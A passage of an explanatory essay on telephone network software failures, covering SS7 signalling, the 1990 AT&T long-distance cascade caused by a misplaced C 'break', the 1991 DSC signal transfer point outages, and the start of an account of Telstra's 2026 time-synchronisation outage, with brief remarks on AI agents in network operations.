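# Telephone network software failures and the automation of critical infrastructure

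## How telephone networks depend on software

A telephone network connects any subscriber to any other on request. Operators first made the connections by hand at plugboards, then electromechanical relays took over, and since the 1960s computers have done more and more of the work. The Bell System, the group of companies around AT&T that then ran most American telephone service, tried out a computer-controlled exchange at Morris, Illinois, in 1959 and put its successor into regular service in 1965 (Toy, 1978, *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*). Engineers call such a computer a switch. It connects calls between lines, which run to subscribers, and trunks, which run to other switches. Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), pointed out that by the 1990s even a switch with few features could need several million lines of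 code.

Telephone companies were among the first to run critical infrastructure on software, so they have had more time than most industries to learn how it fails. Their failures are also unusually well documented. Since 1992, American carriers have had to report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, which has published investigations of some of the worst. Many of these outages began in the systems that set up calls, which subscribers never notice, rather than in the lines that carry them.

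### A long-distance call in 1990

In 1990, an AT&T call from New York to Los Angeles went first to a local exchange, a switch owned by the caller's local telephone company. The exchange passed the call to one of AT&T's long-distance switches, a model called the 4ESS. AT&T had 114 of these switches across the country, each able to handle up to 700,000 calls an hour, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper that draws on press coverage of the period.

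The 4ESS scanned a list of 14 possible routes for the call. At the same time, it sent the called number over a separate data network to check whether the far switch could deliver the call to the local company there. If the far switch was busy, the caller heard a busy signal and the first switch released the line. If it was free, a computer on the data network made a reservation there, the switches checked the connection, and the call went through. According to Burke, the whole process took four to six seconds.

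That data network is the signalling network, and its common standard is Signaling System 7, or SS7. The messages themselves are simple enough to list. Doskow, in *Signaling System 7 (SS7)*, a tutorial by an engineer at the telephone company Bell Atlantic, gives the sequence for two switches with a trunk between them:

1. The caller's switch works out from the dialled digits which switch serves the called number. It picks an idle trunk to that switch and sends an "initial address message", which identifies the trunk and both telephone numbers.
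2. The called party's switch finds the line free and replies with an "address complete message". It rings the telephone and sends a ringing tone back along the trunk.
3. When the reply arrives, the caller's switch connects the caller to the trunk, and the caller hears the ringing.
4. Somebody picks up. The called party's switch sends an "answer message", and the trunk now carries speech both ways.
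5. The caller hangs up. A release message and its acknowledgement make the trunk idle again.

Voices travel over the trunk, while the messages travel over signalling links, which are data lines that ran at 56 or 64 kilobits a second. If the reply in step 2 never arrives, the caller's switch does not connect the caller to the trunk, and the call fails even though the trunk and every cable between New York and Los Angeles are intact. According to Doskow, switches that cannot exchange signalling cannot complete any calls between them. Conversations already under way do not need the signalling network until somebody hangs up, so a signalling failure first affects people trying to start a call.

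Despite this weakness, a separate signaling network solved problems with older networks, which sent signals down the same trunk that would carry the voices. *Call Setup and Switching*, a set of university lecture notes by Dordal, explains that idle trunks carried a tone of 2,600 hertz, and that anyone who could produce the tone could seize a trunk and dial again while paying only for the original call. Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, could whistle it. A separate network prevented this. It was also faster, and it let a switch exchange messages with machines to which it had no trunk. Toll-free calls depend on this ability because an 800 number is not a real line, so the switch must suspend the call and query a database for the number or carrier behind it.

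Moving signals from the voice trunks to a separate network created a new kind of dependence. Previously, a broken trunk put only itself out of service, but a problem in a signalling network that serves thousands of trunks can idle all of them.

### Signal transfer points

Switches send their signalling messages to a signal transfer point, a computer that reads the address on each message and forwards it towards its destination, much as a router does on the internet. Each switch therefore does not need a signalling link to every other switch.

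Because so much depends on signal transfer points, North American carriers install them in pairs, usually at different sites. Every switch links to both members of its pair and can use either. Another link joins the two members, and four links join one pair to the next. If a signal transfer point breaks or somebody cuts a link, messages can take another route.

SS7 messages also carry information about the condition of the network. One kind indicates that the route to a certain switch is congested and that only high-priority traffic should go there; another indicates that a trunk is going out of service for maintenance. Switches act on these messages automatically, which is useful when the message is accurate and the receiving switch handles it properly. The collapse of AT&T's long-distance network in January 1990 began when a switch mishandled such a message.

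### A mobile phone and the mobile core

A mobile phone moves about and connects by radio to a nearby base station instead of by a line to an exchange. Before it can work normally, it has to register with the mobile core, the central systems that also set up its calls and data sessions.

On a 4G network, registration begins with a data connection. *Guide to LTE Security* (Cichonski, Franklin and Bartock, 2017), a NIST publication on 4G, or LTE, describes the steps. The phone sends a request that includes its subscriber identity, and the base station forwards it to the core. The phone's SIM card and a database in the core hold the same secret key. The core sends the phone a random number, the SIM card combines it with the key in a cryptographic function, and the phone returns the result. If this matches the result the core computed, the core admits the phone. Registration also gives the phone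 an internet address and a default connection.

The component that manages all this is separate from the machines that carry calls and web pages. Engineers call the managing part the control plane and the part that carries traffic the user plane. Older networks had the same division between the signalling network and the trunks.

On 4G, a voice call is a stream of data, and a group of systems called the IP Multimedia Subsystem handles it. The FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020) describes how this works at T-Mobile, one of the largest American carriers. A phone must also register with this subsystem before it can make or receive any 4G or Wi-Fi call. Three nodes then manage the secure connection to the phone, route its calls and start the connection with the other party. The subsystem renews registrations periodically to keep the information current.

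A phone that cannot register with the voice subsystem lacks the secure connection it needs to request a call, and the network lacks the up-to-date record it needs to deliver one. The phone may still show a strong radio signal and load web pages, since data does not require this registration. In 2020 most T-Mobile phones also kept a registration with the older 2G and 3G networks and could fall back on those, which reduced the effect of a failed registration but did not eliminate it. When the network's core fails, data service stops too. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024) describes how the Canadian carrier's radio network stayed up while its core was down, and mobile customers had no service.

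FCC rules require carriers to put through calls to 911, the American emergency number, even from phones that have not registered. T-Mobile's network sends these calls to a separate node. An unregistered phone typically displays "SOS" and can still reach 911 in most cases, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024). A working network, either the phone's own or another carrier's, still has to carry the call.

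### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in the system. An error is the wrong internal state that results when something triggers the fault. A failure is the loss of service.

The FCC's *March 8th, 2017 AT&T VoLTE 911 Outage Report and Recommendations* (2017) describes how AT&T handled 911 calls that its customers made over 4G. AT&T sent data about each call to one of two subcontractors, Comtech or West, depending on the region. The subcontractor worked out which emergency call centre should answer and sent the data back. AT&T's gateways accepted such data only from a list of trusted internet addresses.

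The fault was a version of the list without the proper Comtech addresses, which got into AT&T's inventory records at some point before March 2017. It did no harm there because the live network had its own, correct list, and AT&T's routine checks missed the mismatch. On 8 March, during work on an unrelated project, AT&T made a change that pushed the inventory record onto the live network. The gateways now held the wrong list, which was the error. This broke the connection to Comtech and caused the failure, a five-hour loss of 911 service for nearly all of AT&T's 4G voice customers. About 12,600 people tried to call 911 and could not get through in the usual way.

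One could also blame the lack of any check that would have caught the bad record, and the FCC concluded that additional checks would probably have prevented the outage. The defect sat in the records without any effect for an unknown time, and AT&T could not establish when or why it got there. Months of good service are therefore weak evidence that a network contains no serious fault, since the event that would activate it may not have happened yet.

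### How much downtime is allowed

Availability is the share of time a service works. A year has 525,600 minutes, and "five nines", or 99.999 percent, leaves 0.001 percent of them for downtime:

525,600 × 0.00001 ≈ 5.3 minutes a year.

AT&T's old target for a switch was stricter still. Kuhn gives it as at most two hours of failure in 40 years, which is 3 minutes a year, or an availability of roughly 99.9994 percent.

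Kuhn also cites a lower objective of 99.93 percent availability for local exchange networks, which allows about six hours of downtime a year. Telephone companies could have improved on this by buying more capacity, but customers would have had to pay for it.

No single processor of the 1960s or 1970s could run for decades with two hours of failure, so the Bell System duplicated them. Toy gives the standard formula for a pair in which one unit takes over while engineers repair the other. If each unit fails at a rate λ and repairs proceed at a rate μ, the average time until both are down together is

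μ / (2λ²).

Either of the two units may fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ, where λ is the failure rate of one unit. A repair lasts 1/μ on average, and the chance that the other unit fails in that time is about λ/μ. Both units therefore fail together at a rate of about 2λ²/μ, and the average time between such failures is the inverse, μ/(2λ²). If a processor fails once every 1,000 hours and takes two hours to repair, a single processor goes down about every six weeks, while a pair goes down together about once in 250,000 hours, or 28 years.

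The formula assumes that the two units fail independently, which is reasonable for a burnt-out component. But when both units run a program with the same mistake, the input that stops one may well stop the other, so the 28-year figure does not apply to such failures.

An average also doesn't show whether downtime is concentrated in a few long outages. The 1990 collapse lasted nine hours, which is about as much downtime as five nines allows in a century. A country's network can have such an outage and still report a good average over a long enough period, especially if some calls get through.

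### Fixed automation and AI agents

Electronic telephone switches have always made some decisions automatically. According to Toy, the Bell System's 1965 switch ran two identical processors in step while circuits compared their internal values. A mismatch started a program that determined which processor was faulty, took it out of service and ran diagnostics on it. If the active processor could not do this before a timer ran out, special circuits assembled the duplicated parts into different combinations until one passed a test program, which was structured like a maze with a single correct path.

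Call routing is automatic too. In the scheme Dordal describes, a switch has a table that lists a preferred next step and alternatives for each destination. The switch tries them in order and cancels the call if all are full. Kuhn estimated that about half of the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors. Operators also watched the switches around the clock, and when the automatic remedies failed, they could reconfigure the network by hand, sometimes within minutes.

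All of this is fixed automation. Engineers decided beforehand which conditions the machine would check for and what it would do about each.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as commands that read or change a network. If an agent is asked to find out why calls between two cities are failing, the model chooses a first command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command. Its tools and permissions limit what it can do, but within those limits nobody has written out the sequence of commands in advance, and a second attempt at the same task may go differently.

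Agents in this sense differ in what their tools let them do. An agent with read-only commands can only give an engineer a diagnosis. One with other tools might draft a change for someone to approve, or make the change itself. A model that only sorts alarms by urgency is not an agent, because it has no tools and no further steps to choose.

Automation that follows fixed rules can still be unsafe. Engineers can inspect and test each rule, but they cannot easily foresee what 114 switches will do when all of them apply the same rules to one another's messages. In January 1990, recovery software spread the trouble from switch to switch by doing what its code specified.

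Telephone engineers learned a good deal from outages like that one about cascading failure, in which one component's fault, or its recovery, causes others to fail in turn. They also learned about change control, the rules by which a company assesses, approves, tests, introduces, checks and reverses changes to a live system. The automation on their networks was fixed, and people planned the changes. Which of those lessons still hold when an AI agent diagnoses the trouble, proposes the remedy or carries it out?

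## The collapse of the American long-distance network in January 1990

In a cascading failure, each component after the first fails because of another's fault or recovery. If an ice storm brings down forty telephone exchanges in one night, that is not a cascade, because each exchange would have failed whatever happened to the others.

The difference matters most during repairs. After a storm, crews can repair the exchanges in any order, and each one stays fixed. In a cascade, a restored component may fail again because its neighbours are still sending it whatever made it fail, or its return may make them fail. Someone has to weaken the link between the components before the repairs will last.

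A defect shared by many components needs a trigger to cause a cascade. AT&T's long-distance switches all had the same programming mistake from December 1989, but they worked for about a month. Then one switch in New York reset itself, and the messages it sent afterwards activated the mistake in neighbouring switches.

### The afternoon of 15 January

The trouble began at about 2:25 pm Eastern time on a Monday, Martin Luther King Day. Red warning signals spread within seconds across a wall of 72 screens at AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster, New Jersey, according to Burke. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave the clearest early explanation to the trade journal *Telephony*. *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1990), an online forum about the hazards of computers, reprinted his comments.

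A piece of trunk interface equipment, which joins a switch to its trunks, developed a fault in New York that it could not correct. In a routine recovery that worked as intended, the New York switch's software reinitialised the equipment, which took four to six seconds. Meanwhile, the switch accepted no new calls and sent a message to the other 4ESS switches linked to it to hold back their traffic.

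An update that AT&T had loaded in December changed how switches returned to service. Under the old software, a returning switch sent a message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. Under the new software, it simply started sending calls. A neighbouring switch treated the first initial address message, which opens a call, as the sign that the sender was back, and updated its own records. Seese described this as an improvement that let switches react more quickly.

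Calls kept arriving while a neighbouring switch changed its records. If two initial address messages from New York reached it within about ten milliseconds of each other during the change, its software overwrote data it needed. According to btw.media's summary of AT&T's technical statement, the damage was in the processor that connects a switch to the signalling network. Self-checks found the damaged data, and the processor reset. Its duplicate took over, received another close pair of messages while making the same change, and reset as well. The switch then had no access to signalling and could not set up calls, although its voice circuits still worked.

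Like New York, the neighbouring switch then sent out messages that it was out of service, recovered in a few seconds, and began sending the calls that had backed up. The switches around it started to update their records, and some received two messages too close together. Sterling writes in *Crashing The System* that Atlanta, St. Louis and Detroit went down next and that the network was crippled in about ten minutes.

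A switch that had recovered could fail again almost at once, because it still ran the faulty program and the switches around it were still dropping out and coming back. The cascade therefore continued after its first pass through the network and lasted nine hours.

Sources differ on how many of the 114 switches went down. Seese told *Telephony* that all of them had the new code, and AT&T told its employees that the event had affected every switch. According to Sterling, 34 switches still used an older signalling system and escaped the direct effects. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990), published in the *New York Times* the next morning, reported that the previous system was still handling most of the network's calls. These accounts are consistent if a switch could hold the new code without depending on the new signalling network, and if "affected" includes switches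 that were only overloaded by calls from elsewhere. Nobody has published a switch-by-switch record that would settle the question.

Accounts also differ on the trigger. Burke writes that the New York switch reset because a routine self-test indicated that it was near its load limit. Time's *Ghost in The Machine*, which Burke cites, likewise describes a New York computer that wrongly registered an overload. Seese blamed the trunk equipment. Seese's account deserves more weight because it came from the company that held the records, and because the day was a holiday on which banks and government offices were closed. The overload story may have come from a technical term, since Seese called the message that New York sent out a "congestion signal", whatever the reason for sending it. The cascade would have run the same course either way, because it needed only a switch that stopped and returned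 to service.

### The misplaced "break"

The best-known account of the programming mistake blames one word, "break", in a program written in the language C. Burke gives the program in pseudocode, an informal outline of what the code does. In slightly plainer words, and with Burke's line numbers, it runs:

```
 1  while messages are waiting:
 2      point to the next message
 3      copy it
 4      choose a case by the type of message:
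 5          case "incoming message":
 6              if its sender is marked out of service:
 7                  if the write buffer is empty:
 8                      report the sender "in service" to the status map
 9                  else:
10                      break
11              handle the message; set pointers to its optional fields
12              break
13      work on the optional fields
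```

The switch's status map records which other switches are in service. The write buffer appears to hold changes before they reach that map.

Suppose New York has just come back into service and sends one call. A message is waiting, so the loop on line 1 begins, and lines 2 and 3 find and copy the message. Line 4 sorts it by type and leads to line 5. New York is still marked out of service, so the program goes from line 6 to line 7. The write buffer is empty, so line 8 reports that New York is back, and the program skips lines 9 and 10. Line 11 handles the message and sets pointers to where its optional fields begin in memory. The "break" on line 12 ends the choice that opened on line 4, and line 13 uses those pointers to process the optional fields correctly.

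If New York sends two calls less than ten milliseconds apart, the program treats the first just as before. When the second arrives, the status map has not yet been updated and still lists New York as out of service, so the program again goes from line 6 to line 7. This time the write buffer is not empty, because it still holds the change from the first message, so the program goes to line 9 and then to the "break" on line 10.

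The programmer apparently meant the "break" on line 10 to end only the test on line 7. New York's return was already on its way to the map, so the program had nothing to add and could continue at line 11. But in C, a "break" doesn't end an "if". It ends the nearest enclosing loop or choice of cases, which here is the choice that opened on line 4. The program therefore skips line 11 and goes to line 13, where it starts work on the second message's optional fields without having set the pointers to them. According to Burke, this work overwrote the data, presumably because the pointers still held addresses set earlier. The program would have been correct without the "break" on line 10.

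This pseudocode is a later reconstruction. btw.media found no public source that contains the original code, and Burke's version cannot be right in every detail. Line 1 runs the loop only while two buffers both hold messages, but line 2 takes the message from one or the other.

The story is much older than Burke's essay. Two posts in an online argument about C, *problems/risks due to programming language* (Wolfe, 1990) and *problems/risks due to programming language, stories requested* (Leonard, 1990), quote copies of a message whose forwarding headers somebody had removed. The copy in Leonard's post is dated 19 January 1990, four days after the outage. Some participants used the message as evidence against C. *Errors aren't that simple* (Emuleomo, 1990) quotes a reply from a correspondent with an AT&T address, who asked one of them whether they knew the details of the crash at all.

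Accounts also differ on where the "break" was. Burke puts it in the "else" part of the test, while *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, a note about a software testing tool, puts it in the "if" part. In both versions, the program leaves the whole switch statement too early. The story is plausible because it fits AT&T's report that a second message, arriving while a processor was updating its records, could damage data. That report, which gives a window of a hundredth of a second, does not depend on whether a "break" was the cause.

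### When a cascade grows

Most telephone switch resets cause no serious problems. A small model with invented traffic figures helps explain why one might bring down a country's long-distance service. AT&T's engineers did not use this model.

Let a returning switch send messages to *k* neighbours, and let each neighbour fail with probability *p*. On average the returning switch then brings down *kp* others. Each of those returns in its turn and brings down *kp* more, so that after *n* rounds the expected number of switches failing is

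(*kp*)ⁿ.

If *kp* is greater than 1, the cascade grows. If it is less than 1, the cascade dies out.

The probability *p* depends on traffic. Suppose that messages from the returning switch reach a neighbour at random moments, at an average rate of *r* a second. The chance that at least one more message arrives in the 10 milliseconds after the first is

*p* = 1 − e^(−0.01*r*).

With 20 neighbours, the model gives these results:

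| Messages a second to each neighbour (*r*) | Chance that a neighbour fails (*p*) | Failures caused by each failure (*kp*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 | Doubles every round |
| 5.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Threshold |
| 4.1 | 0.04 | 0.8 | Dies out |

At 10.5 messages a second, one failure leads to 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so the sixth round affects more than half of AT&T's switches. At 4.1 messages a second, each failure causes an average of 0.8 more, so one reset leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures, including the original, before the cascade ends. With the same software, increasing traffic by a factor of about two and a half turns a brief outage in a few cities into a national collapse.

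The real network was more complicated than the model. AT&T reported that a processor stayed vulnerable for several seconds after a neighbouring switch came back into service, so two messages had many chances to arrive close together, while the model allows for only one. On the other hand, the model leaves out the duplicate processor, which also had to fail before the switch lost its signalling. The model also assumes that calls arrive at a steady rate, but calls delayed by a reset would have arrived in bursts.

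*kp* did not stay constant either. As switches dropped out, their calls shifted to the remaining ones, and Sterling points out that this made close pairs of messages more likely there. Callers who could not get through dialled again, which added more messages. A cascade that began just above the threshold could therefore have moved well above it.

### Why the safeguards did not stop it

AT&T's network had a great deal of spare equipment. Every switch had a duplicate signalling processor, there was a backup signalling network, and a call could take any of several routes through other switches. Spare equipment protects against parts that break, but it did not help here because the duplicate processor ran the same program as the main one and received the same kind of traffic. The loss of both was a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause disables components that are supposed to be independent.

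The December update that introduced the mistake was meant to add protection. AT&T's statement said the update was intended to speed up access to the backup signalling network, according to btw.media. Robert Allen, AT&T's chairman, told reporters that the fault seemed to lie in a new backup feature intended to make the network more reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown*.

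Different software helped protect MCI and Sprint, AT&T's main rivals. Both also used the new signalling technology, but Sims reported that they had no trouble in their own networks, only a flood of calls from AT&T's customers. This suggests that the fault lay in AT&T's program, not in the signalling standard. If Sterling is right about the 34 switches on the older signalling system, they too kept working because they differed from the rest.

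The self-checks found the damaged data, and the processor reset before it could use them. Seese explained that a switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. A reset is a good remedy for a rare, local error, since it clears the memory and takes a few seconds. In January 1990, however, traffic from other switches caused the damage, so a reset removed the damage but not its cause. Resets also made the problem worse, because switches returning to service set off the failures.

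Burke describes the network as a "paranoid democracy", in which switches and other modules constantly monitored one another to determine which were "sane". This arrangement can isolate one bad switch among many good ones, but it does not work well when nearly all of them have the same defect, because each switch will respond correctly to its neighbours' failures and then fail in the same way.

Recovery software is a likely place for a mistake like this to survive. Ordinary call-handling code runs millions of times a day, so its mistakes tend to be found soon. The code that handles a neighbouring switch's return to service runs only after that switch has gone out of service, when the network is already in an unusual state. Kuhn estimates that about half of a switch's software exists to detect and correct errors, which gives some idea of how much code normal traffic seldom uses.

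AT&T said it had tested the update rigorously in the laboratory but had not predicted this exact combination of events. John Hertzog of the RAND Corporation told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could test every situation in such a complex system. This is true but too general to explain much. Checking a switch before and after a reset would have missed the fault, which existed only during the seconds in between. To find it, testers would have had to bring a switch back from a reset under realistic traffic and watch the neighbouring switches.

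Even then, testers in a small laboratory could have found the reset without finding the cascade. With five switches around the returning one and *p* at 0.10, *kp* is only 0.5. They might have seen a neighbouring switch reset and recover in a few seconds.

The mistake also went unnoticed during a month of live use that included the busy Christmas season. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that the program had been in all the switching stations without major trouble until that Monday. Company officials told Sims that the malfunction could have begun at any station and that they did not yet know why it had begun in New York. Even in heavy traffic, it could begin only after a switch had stopped and returned to service, and Sterling writes that this rarely happened to AT&T's switches.

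Some switches may have reset during that month without starting a cascade, but this is a guess, because no public record lists earlier resets. In the model, even when *kp* is 2, about 12 percent of returning switches (0.9²⁰) bring down no neighbour, and the share is larger when traffic is lighter. Public sources also do not record whether AT&T loaded the update into a few switches before the rest. Burke puts the loading in early December, while Seese and AT&T's statement put it in the middle of the month, and the company's own date is the better one.

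### Would branch testing have found the mistake?

A program has a branch wherever it can go one way or another. Branch coverage, also called C1 coverage, measures how many of these branches a set of tests has run, and it is complete when the tests have run every branch at least once. *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, which promotes a coverage-measuring tool, argues that complete C1 coverage would have revealed the bug. Its reasoning is that AT&T's tests can never have run the "break", because the testers would have noticed the odd behaviour that followed.

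In Burke's version, the program reaches line 10 only if the sender is marked out of service and the write buffer is occupied. In live traffic this is rare, because two messages must arrive within ten milliseconds of each other at the right moment. But a programmer testing this routine alone can set both conditions by hand. If a coverage report had listed line 10 as never run, somebody could have written the missing test in an afternoon.

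But the tester might not have seen anything wrong. Even by the note's account, tests may have run the faulty line without anyone examining the output closely enough. The damage also depended on what the pointers held when the program skipped line 11. In a test that started with clean memory, they might have pointed to a harmless location.

The premise that AT&T never ran the line in testing is inferred from the outage, and AT&T's coverage figures are not public. The code is also second-hand, and the argument comes from a seller of the remedy it proposes. Complete branch coverage would probably have improved the odds of catching the mistake, perhaps by a lot. It would not have warned of a cascade, because it measures what one program has run, not how 114 copies of it affect one another. The lack of warning would not have mattered if the testers had fixed the bug, but they would have had no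 particular reason to treat it as urgent.

### How the outage ended

AT&T's engineers tried their standard procedures first, and none worked. Sims quoted a technician at Bedminster who called the scene "chaotic and almost out of control". By late afternoon the engineers had traced the trouble to the new software, and Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, began working on a way to override it.

AT&T stopped the cascade by reducing the number of messages. According to btw.media, it suspended signalling traffic on the backup links, which lightened the load on the processors that kept resetting. An AT&T bulletin to employees, preserved in a collection of mailing-list messages from Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990), puts the software overrides at about 10 pm. The last link cleared at 11:30 pm. The switches still contained the faulty program, but with fewer messages, pairs arrived close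 together less often, and a switch could return to service without bringing down enough others to sustain the cascade.

The engineers restored the network by turning off part of its protection. This was hard to think of while calls were failing across the country, because people naturally want more signalling capacity in that situation. It also let the engineers stop the outage before they fully understood it.

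Sterling estimates that cutting out the backup network halved the messages that were setting off the resets. In the model, halving the rate from 10.5 to 5.25 a second only brings *kp* down to about 1.02, still at the threshold, so something else may have helped. Burke writes that the system stabilised once network loads were low enough, and by 11:30 pm on the East Coast many people had stopped calling. The sources give no message counts, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the engineers' work and how much to the drop in calls.

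On Tuesday AT&T replaced the update with the previous program. It then reproduced the fault in a laboratory, corrected it, and tested the correction before restoring the backup links. Sterling writes that it took a couple of weeks to replicate the problem exactly and go through the software line by line.

### How many calls failed

Burke estimates that over 50 million calls were blocked, while Sterling estimates that some 70 million were not completed. The two estimates may cover different periods, judging by AT&T's own figures in a question-and-answer sheet for employees, which Tamkin and colleagues also preserve.

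The network handled 148 million call attempts on 15 January and completed 83 million, 35 million of them during the outage. The other 65 million attempts that day failed, which is close to Sterling's number. But on a typical business day the network handled 110 million attempts and completed 80 to 85 million, because many callers reached a busy line or gave up. Some of the 65 million would therefore have failed without the outage, and some failed before it began.

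A rough calculation shows how many calls failed during the outage. AT&T completed 83 − 35 = 48 million calls during the rest of the day. At the usual completion rate of about 75 percent, those came from around 64 million attempts. That leaves 84 million attempts during the nine-hour outage, of which 35 million succeeded and 49 million failed, almost exactly Burke's figure. About 42 percent of attempts therefore got through, slightly less than the "about half" reported in the newspapers.

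The number of call attempts is higher than the number of people calling, because one person could try several times. A spokeswoman for Hilton told Sims that persistence paid off, though it might take ten calls to get through. For the first hours, AT&T's operators refused to give callers the access codes that would have put their calls through on MCI or Sprint, so anyone who did not know the codes could only dial AT&T again. Allen later admitted that this refusal had compounded the problem.

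Because so many people did, the day's total of 83 million completed calls was about the same as on an ordinary business day, and the failure cannot be detected from that number alone.

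## Shared suppliers and shared inputs: the outages of 1991 and July 2026

In January 1990, one programming mistake stopped both AT&T's main signalling processors and their spares. This was a common-mode failure, in which machines fail from a shared cause. Unlike a cascade, it can also affect machines that never exchange messages.

Even a rare shared cause of failure cancels much of the benefit of a spare. The two processors in the earlier example each fail once every 1,000 hours and, if they fail independently, are both down together only about once in 28 years. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that stops both, such a failure happens every 100,000 hours. Together with the independent coincidences, it brings the pair down about every 71,000 hours, or eight years. With a third processor, three independent failures would coincide only once in thousands of years, but the shared cause would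 still stop all three every 11 years.

Components can fail from a shared cause in at least three ways. They can run the same code, as AT&T's switches did. They can come from the same supplier, which may put one mistake into products that otherwise differ and belong to unrelated customers. Or they can rely on the same input, so that a wrong input makes even correct programs fail together.

A company usually knows which of its machines run the same program, but it may know much less about what its supplier has sent to other companies or where its inputs ultimately come from.

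### One wrong character

DSC Communications, a company in Plano, Texas, made signal transfer points, the computers that forward messages between telephone switches. Between December 1990 and April 1991, DSC sent a software change to five of the seven regional companies that had provided most local telephone service since the break-up of the Bell System in 1984. Frank Perpiglia, a DSC vice president, told a House subcommittee that DSC normally tested such software for four months but had skipped that testing because the change was small. He said the flaw was three wrong binary digits among millions of correct ones. *To Test or Not to Test the Software*, a teaching case on computing ethics by Zubairi, reprints the *Washington Post*'s account of this testimony.

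DSC and Bell Communications Research, the regional companies' joint laboratory, later gave a fuller explanation. According to the Deseret News, a DSC programmer had typed the numeral 6 instead of the letter D in a line of 23 characters. The line was a patch meant to fix a fault in the database that signal transfer points used to route calls.

The wrong character and the three wrong digits may be the same error. Programmers often write machine code in hexadecimal, in which one character stands for four binary digits. 6 is 0110 and D is 1101, so replacing one with the other changes three of the four digits. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the dates in the two accounts do not match. The Deseret News puts the field test that led to the patch in June, but according to Perpiglia, DSC had finished distributing the change by April.

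When a circuit board or another small part failed, a signal transfer point should have routed calls around it. Because of the error, the transfer point instead sent out a flood of false maintenance messages. Maintenance messages generally have priority over the ones that set up calls, so they crowded the calls out.

The flood also disabled neighbouring machines. Dispater (1991), in *Phrack World News*, a hacker magazine's news digest, reprints two *New York Times* reports that describe how. On 26 June, the Chesapeake and Potomac company, which served the Washington region, was increasing the traffic on one of its four signal transfer points when the machine began to malfunction about 11:40 am. It overwhelmed the others with false signals when it should have shut down and left its traffic to them. About two hours later, one of Pacific Bell's four machines in Los Angeles reported trouble to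 the other three, and all four froze. According to the Risks Digest (1991), Pacific Bell's head of network services explained that the other machines had acted on the wrong information.

Each company's outage was therefore a cascade, but no cascade could have spread from one coast to the other, because the failing machines on the two coasts were not linked. The companies had the supplier's mistake in common, since the slightly different versions of the software they ran all contained the flaw.

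Most of the figures below come from the Deseret News. The information about the 10 June failure comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*, which describes an FCC investigation.

| Date in 1991 | Place | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Los Angeles | No figure | No figure |
| 26 June | Washington, DC, Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours |
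| 26 June | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours |
| 1 July | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours |
| 1 July | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 July | Pittsburgh | The same 1 million | 3 hours |

The reported figures differ most for the Washington region. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Service Disrupted by Overload*, published the next day, gives 6.7 million customers there, and TIME gives 6.3 million. The lower figure of 5 million fits best with *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a survey by GAO, the audit office of Congress, which gives 8 million people for the two June outages together. The Deseret News's national total of "more than 12 million" seems to include the Pittsburgh customers twice, since its listed outages add up to 12.4 million with the repeat and 11.4 million without it.

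Signalling failures were rare but very large. GAO's survey attributes only 14 of the 1,006 outages of 1990 and 1991 to signalling facilities, but those 14 affected 9.6 million customers. That is an average of almost 700,000 per outage, compared with about 28,000 for an outage at a local switch.

### Why the companies suspected a coincidence

Pacific Bell and Chesapeake and Potomac both said at first that their failures on 26 June were probably or certainly unrelated. A Pacific Bell spokesman told the *New York Times*, "Someone wins the lottery every week." DSC also said this at first, although it had made the equipment in both places.

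The spokesman had a point, because coincidences happen given enough companies and enough days, but two within a week were unlikely. If each of the seven regional companies suffered such a collapse once a year, on a random day, two particular companies would fail on the same day about once in 365 years. Seven companies make 21 pairs, so some pair would fail together about once in 17 years. In 1991 it happened on 26 June and again on 1 July, to the same two corporate groups.

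The coincidence was believable because the companies had different owners, separate networks and different versions of the software, and were a continent apart. Key operations staff at Bell Atlantic, the parent of Chesapeake and Potomac, apparently did not know of Pacific Bell's failure on 10 June, which would have been useful evidence.

DSC sent half a dozen engineers to each affected area, while 200 others searched for the cause at headquarters. On 4 July a diagnostic feature of the system narrowed the search to 200 lines of software, which the engineers read by eye. They identified the error the next day, nine days after the simultaneous failures on the two coasts. DSC supplied a patch and promised changes that would keep small faults from growing, like a fuse on a power line.

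Five companies had received the faulty change, and some had run it for months, but the reported collapses occurred at only two. The mistake caused a collapse only when something local triggered it, such as a minor fault or a routine adjustment. The delay between installation and failure made the mistake harder to detect, because a company that had installed the patch in the spring had little reason to suspect it in the summer.

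### How a mobile network gets the time

Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, had an outage on 8 July 2026 with a different shared cause. Part of its mobile core received the wrong date.

Mobile networks rely on time both to coordinate radio transmissions and to check security certificates. *Telstra outage*, an article by Netnod, which distributes Sweden's national time, gives the example of 5G cells that alternate between sending and receiving on the same frequencies. Neighbouring cells have to switch together, or they interfere with each other. Machines in the mobile core identify themselves with digital certificates, each of which is valid only between two dates. A machine whose clock is set to 2006 will treat a certificate issued in 2025 as not yet valid.

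Telstra's core set its clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a standard way for computers to synchronize their clocks. NTP arranges clocks in levels called strata. Reference clocks, such as atomic clocks and GPS receivers, are stratum 0. Each server's stratum is one more than its source's, so a server that takes its time directly from a reference clock is stratum 1, and a server that takes its time from that server is stratum 2.

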